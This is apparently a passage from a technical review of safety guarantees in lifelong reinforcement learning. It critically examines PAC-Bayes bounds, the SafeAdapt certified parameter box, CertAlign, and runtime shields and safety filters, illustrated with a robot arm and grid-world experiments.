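Even a tight bound would not limit the harm in a single episode. If the regret is 1,000 after 10,000 episodes of ten steps each, the average gap per episode is only 0.1, but the robot may have lost all ten points in 100 of those episodes. Subtracting a large penalty for spilled coffee from the reward would limit the number of bad episodes but would not prevent any particular one. The bonus for unfamiliar actions also encourages the robot to push a full mug if it has never done so before.

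### An average over tasks and policies

*Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach with an algorithm called EPIC. PAC-Bayes theory applies to learners that produce a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor. It bounds how much worse a predictor drawn from that distribution performs in general than in training.

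EPIC learns a distribution over policy parameters and draws a policy from it for each new task. After every $N$ tasks, it adjusts the distribution to increase average reward, with a penalty for moving far from a reference distribution. The reference moves slowly towards the learned distribution.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that each policy draw depends on earlier ones only through the most recent. After $K$ tasks, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-K^c}$, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

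$$2H\sqrt{\frac{N}{K}}\left(\frac{\lambda r}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)\,s_{\min}}} + K^{c/2}\right).$$

This form is simpler than the published bound and very slightly looser. Here $c$ is any number between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ control how fast the reference moves, $r$ limits how much the policy distribution can change between updates, and $s_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability that any of the distributions assigns to any event.

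Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with $N = 25$, and they use $c = 1/4$ to illustrate the rate. With these values, the second term alone contributes a gap of 58% of the maximum possible reward after 2,000 tasks, the length of their longest experiments. This gap falls to 1% after 100 million tasks.

The first term has a more basic problem, which is that it can make the bound infinite. The practical version of EPIC draws parameters from a Gaussian distribution, which assigns arbitrarily small positive probabilities to some events. Taken literally, this makes $s_{\min}$ zero and the bound infinite. The theorem therefore suits a finite set of candidate policies better than the neural networks in the experiments. EPIC did well against several other lifelong methods in those experiments, but these results are test evidence rather than a formal guarantee.

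A repaired bound would still bound only an average over tasks and policy draws. A robot that fails completely on one task in a hundred loses at most 1% of the maximum average reward, whether it fails by standing still or by smashing a mug. If the theorem used safety cost instead of reward, it would bound the average cost, which is still only a soft constraint.

### A box of safe parameters

*SafeAdapt*, released in April 2026, guarantees before a policy is updated that it will remain safe on an old task. The method starts with a policy that is safe on that task and finds a region of parameter space in which every policy is also safe on it. Later training may move the parameters anywhere inside this region. The 2015 method also confined the parameters, but an engineer had to work out the safe region. With *SafeAdapt*, the engineer only has to specify which actions are forbidden in which states.

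1. **Label the unsafe actions.** A function $U(s,a)$ equals 1 if taking action $a$ in state $s$ has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and 0 otherwise. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal, moving into a hole is unsafe. The program lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there.
2. **Certify a box.** The box allows each parameter $\theta_i$ to move up to $\alpha_i$ in either direction from its old value. The program searches for the largest box in which every policy prefers a safe action in every listed state.
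3. **Clip every later update.** The agent trains on the new task with PPO. After each gradient step, any parameter that has left its interval goes back to the nearest end of it.

A box contains infinitely many policies, so the program can't test each one. It uses interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single number.

Suppose a hidden unit has an input of 1 and a weight between 1.8 and 2.2, so its output lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The safe action's score is this output times a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, which gives a range from 1.62 to 2.42. The unsafe action's score uses a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a range from 0.72 to 1.32. The lowest safe score is above the highest unsafe one, so the safe action scores higher for every combination of weights in these ranges.

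The method can also reject boxes that are safe. If the unsafe action's weight lies between 0.6 and 0.8, its score ranges from 1.08 to 1.76, which overlaps the safe action's range. But both scores use the same hidden output, and the safe action's weight is always larger, so the safe action still scores higher. Interval bound propagation does not account for this because it lets the two scores use different hidden outputs. The error tends to grow with each layer, which makes the certified box smaller than necessary.

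The search for the largest box also requires a quantity with a gradient, which a true-or-false condition such as "the preferred action is safe" doesn't provide. The program therefore uses the total probability of the safe actions. In a state with $m$ safe actions, a total above $m/(m+1)$ guarantees that the most probable action is safe. For example, if two safe actions have a total probability above 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, and the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3.

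Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) developed the box method for supervised learning in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They note that a region containing only the old parameters is always a valid certificate, but it rules out learning. The difficulty is finding a box with enough room to learn, and the largest box isn't always the most useful, because its extra volume may lie in directions that don't help with the next task.

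### Frozen lakes and poisoned apples

*SafeAdapt* compares the method with unconstrained PPO and with EWC on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the holes change position between the old and new tasks. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and must avoid poisoned ones, and both change position between tasks. The table gives averages over ten random seeds. "Critical states" are those with at least one unsafe action.

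| Environment and method | Old task: critical states handled safely | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, unconstrained PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
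| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, unconstrained PPO still chose a safe action in 88% of critical states, yet none of the ten runs reached the goal and nine ended in a hole. A single unsafe choice is enough to cause this if it lies on the agent's path. The network's input included a task label, so in principle it could have learned a separate route for each layout. EWC helped, but four of its ten runs still ended in a hole. The experiment used only one strength for the EWC penalty, and a stronger one might have preserved more safety.

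In Poisoned Apple the mistakes were in states that the agents didn't visit, so every episode was safe. A test that only ran episodes would have missed these mistakes, which could matter if the agent later started from a different position.

The certificate covers safety but not task performance. On the old Poisoned Apple task, the SafeAdapt agent remained safe, but its reward fell by about half, from 1.96 to 0.91, no better than with unconstrained PPO.

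### Where the certificate stops

The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, because the program must check every critical state. The state of the robot arm with the coffee mug consists of 53 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just ten levels would give $10^{53}$ states.

The certificate also requires a complete and correct label. If the engineer forgets a hole, the certificate allows the agent to walk into it. The label covers only the next step, which suits a grid where the agent can stop at any time. A robot moving at 2 metres per second can reach a position from which it can no longer avoid a wall, although none of its earlier actions would have caused a collision in the next step. Every action in that position is unsafe, but the proof assumes there is always a safe one. The robot's label would have to rule out the earlier actions that lead there. *SafeAdapt*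 suggests deriving such a label from a runtime shield, described below.

The guarantee applies only if the agent always takes its most probable action. Suppose the probabilities of four actions are 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, and only the first is safe. An agent that takes the most probable action is safe, but one that samples from these probabilities acts unsafely 72% of the time. PPO samples its actions during training, so the guarantee would not cover an agent that resumed training on the old task.

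The certificate does not protect the agent on the new task, where it has to learn the new hazards by encountering them. In Poisoned Apple, the old policy collected all the safe apples in the new layout but ended with a reward of −0.04, which suggests that it also ate a poisoned one.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task. In Frozen Lake, success on the new task was 100% on 4×4 and 6×6 grids but 88% on 8×8, while safety on the old task stayed at 100%. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between safety and learning that may worsen with grid size. The evidence for this is weak. The 8×8 averages and standard deviations match eight runs rather than the stated ten, so 88% probably means that one run out of eight failed. All grid sizes also used the same network and training settings, which may have suited the largest grid less well.

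A longer sequence of tasks could restrict learning much more. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues handle several tasks by keeping the parameters inside every task's region at once. Suppose the first task allows a parameter to range from 2.6 to 3.4, and training on the second task leaves it at 3.3 and allows a range from 3.0 to 3.6. Only values from 3.0 to 3.4 are safe for both tasks, so a third task would have half the range that the second one had. Their reinforcement learning experiments stopped at two tasks.

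In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli extended the approach with a method called CertAlign. It certifies a set of parameters in which every policy retains its behaviour on the old task, not just its safety. They tested it on Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small spacecraft must land on a pad. They report that CertAlign was the only method to preserve the old behaviour both provably and in practice, and that it could still learn something on the new task.

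Lunar Lander is a step towards real control problems because position, speed and angle vary continuously, but this also makes the guarantee harder to interpret. No list can include every possible state, so a certificate based on a list of states covers the others only if a further argument extends it to them. In supervised learning, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate average performance from a finite sample, so their guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. As with EWC, the behaviour that the method preserves is only as safe as the original behaviour.

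### Blocking actions at runtime

A shield leaves the policy's parameters alone and checks its actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds one automatically from a simplified model of the environment and a formal rule about what must never happen. If $S(s,a)$ is 1 for actions the shield allows and 0 for the rest, the shielded policy, as *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines it, is

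$$\pi_S(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,S(s,a')}.$$

If the shield allows none of the actions, a default policy takes over.

Suppose training on a new task has changed the robot arm's policy so that, near the mug, the arm moves forward with probability 0.9, moves back with probability 0.06 and stops with probability 0.04. The shield blocks the forward movement, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The arm doesn't touch the mug, but without the shield it would still hit it nine times out of ten. This is the masking problem from the previous section, and *SafeAdapt* raises it as an objection to shields.

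The case for shields is that people and objects are exposed to the whole deployed system, not just the network. A shield doesn't depend on how the policy works, so policy updates can't invalidate it. Unlike SafeAdapt, it also protects the robot from the first step of a new task, as long as the dynamics and the safety rule stay the same.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough filter need not reduce performance either. A filter is like a shield, but it works directly on continuous states and may replace an action with a similar safe one. The paper's "perfect" filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe forever. Under such a filter, the agent stays safe throughout training, whatever it learns. An algorithm that converges on ordinary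 problems also converges with the filter, and its best policy, when filtered, earns as much reward as the best safe policy. In experiments on standard simulated safety tasks, filtered agents had no safety violations during training and earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones.

This hard constraint holds before and after an update. But the proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in a safe state, and that the dynamics never change.

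The policy behind a shield can be very unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) trained a policy to control a cart and pole, then made the episodes longer. The policy alone still earned a good reward, but its probability of staying safe fell from 100% to almost zero. With the shield, it was safe in every test. The longer episodes didn't change how the cart moves, so the shield's model was still correct.

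That dependence is acceptable if the shield is never removed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to rely on its filter, but doesn't regard this as a problem when the filter stays on in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the policy learns to avoid actions that the filter would override. If the shield must be removed, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) recommends applying it less and less often, so that the agent can learn which actions to avoid. The agent then learns by making some of the mistakes that the shield used to prevent, so this approach is meant for cases where those mistakes are not critical to safety.

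A policy's own safety still matters when its shield is imperfect. Suppose a shield fails to block one in a thousand unsafe actions, regardless of the policy. A policy that proposes an unsafe action in 1% of steps then executes one about every 100,000 steps, while a policy that proposes one in 90% of steps executes one about every 1,100.

The main argument against shields is that they need a valid model, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* acknowledges, and a lifelong learner works in changing conditions. A shield designed for the dry floor would let the robot travel at 2 metres per second until it was about 25 centimetres from the wall. On the wet floor, full braking from there would only slow it to about 1.7 metres per second before it hit. If a model instead overstates the danger, the shield blocks safe and useful actions. SafeAdapt has a similar weakness, since its label describes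 the old task as it was when the engineer wrote the label.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield meant to keep the model current. The shield estimates the present dynamics from recent movements, as a weighted combination of functions learned in advance. It predicts where each proposed action would lead, adds a safety margin based on its past prediction errors, and rejects actions that fall short of the margin. In simulations with hidden changes in the robot's dynamics, it led to fewer violations than other methods, even in conditions outside the training range. But the shield needs some experience of the new floor before it can estimate the friction. The theorem uses the shield's prediction errors to bound the long-run average cost, so the robot could hit the wall on its first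 approach and still satisfy the bound.
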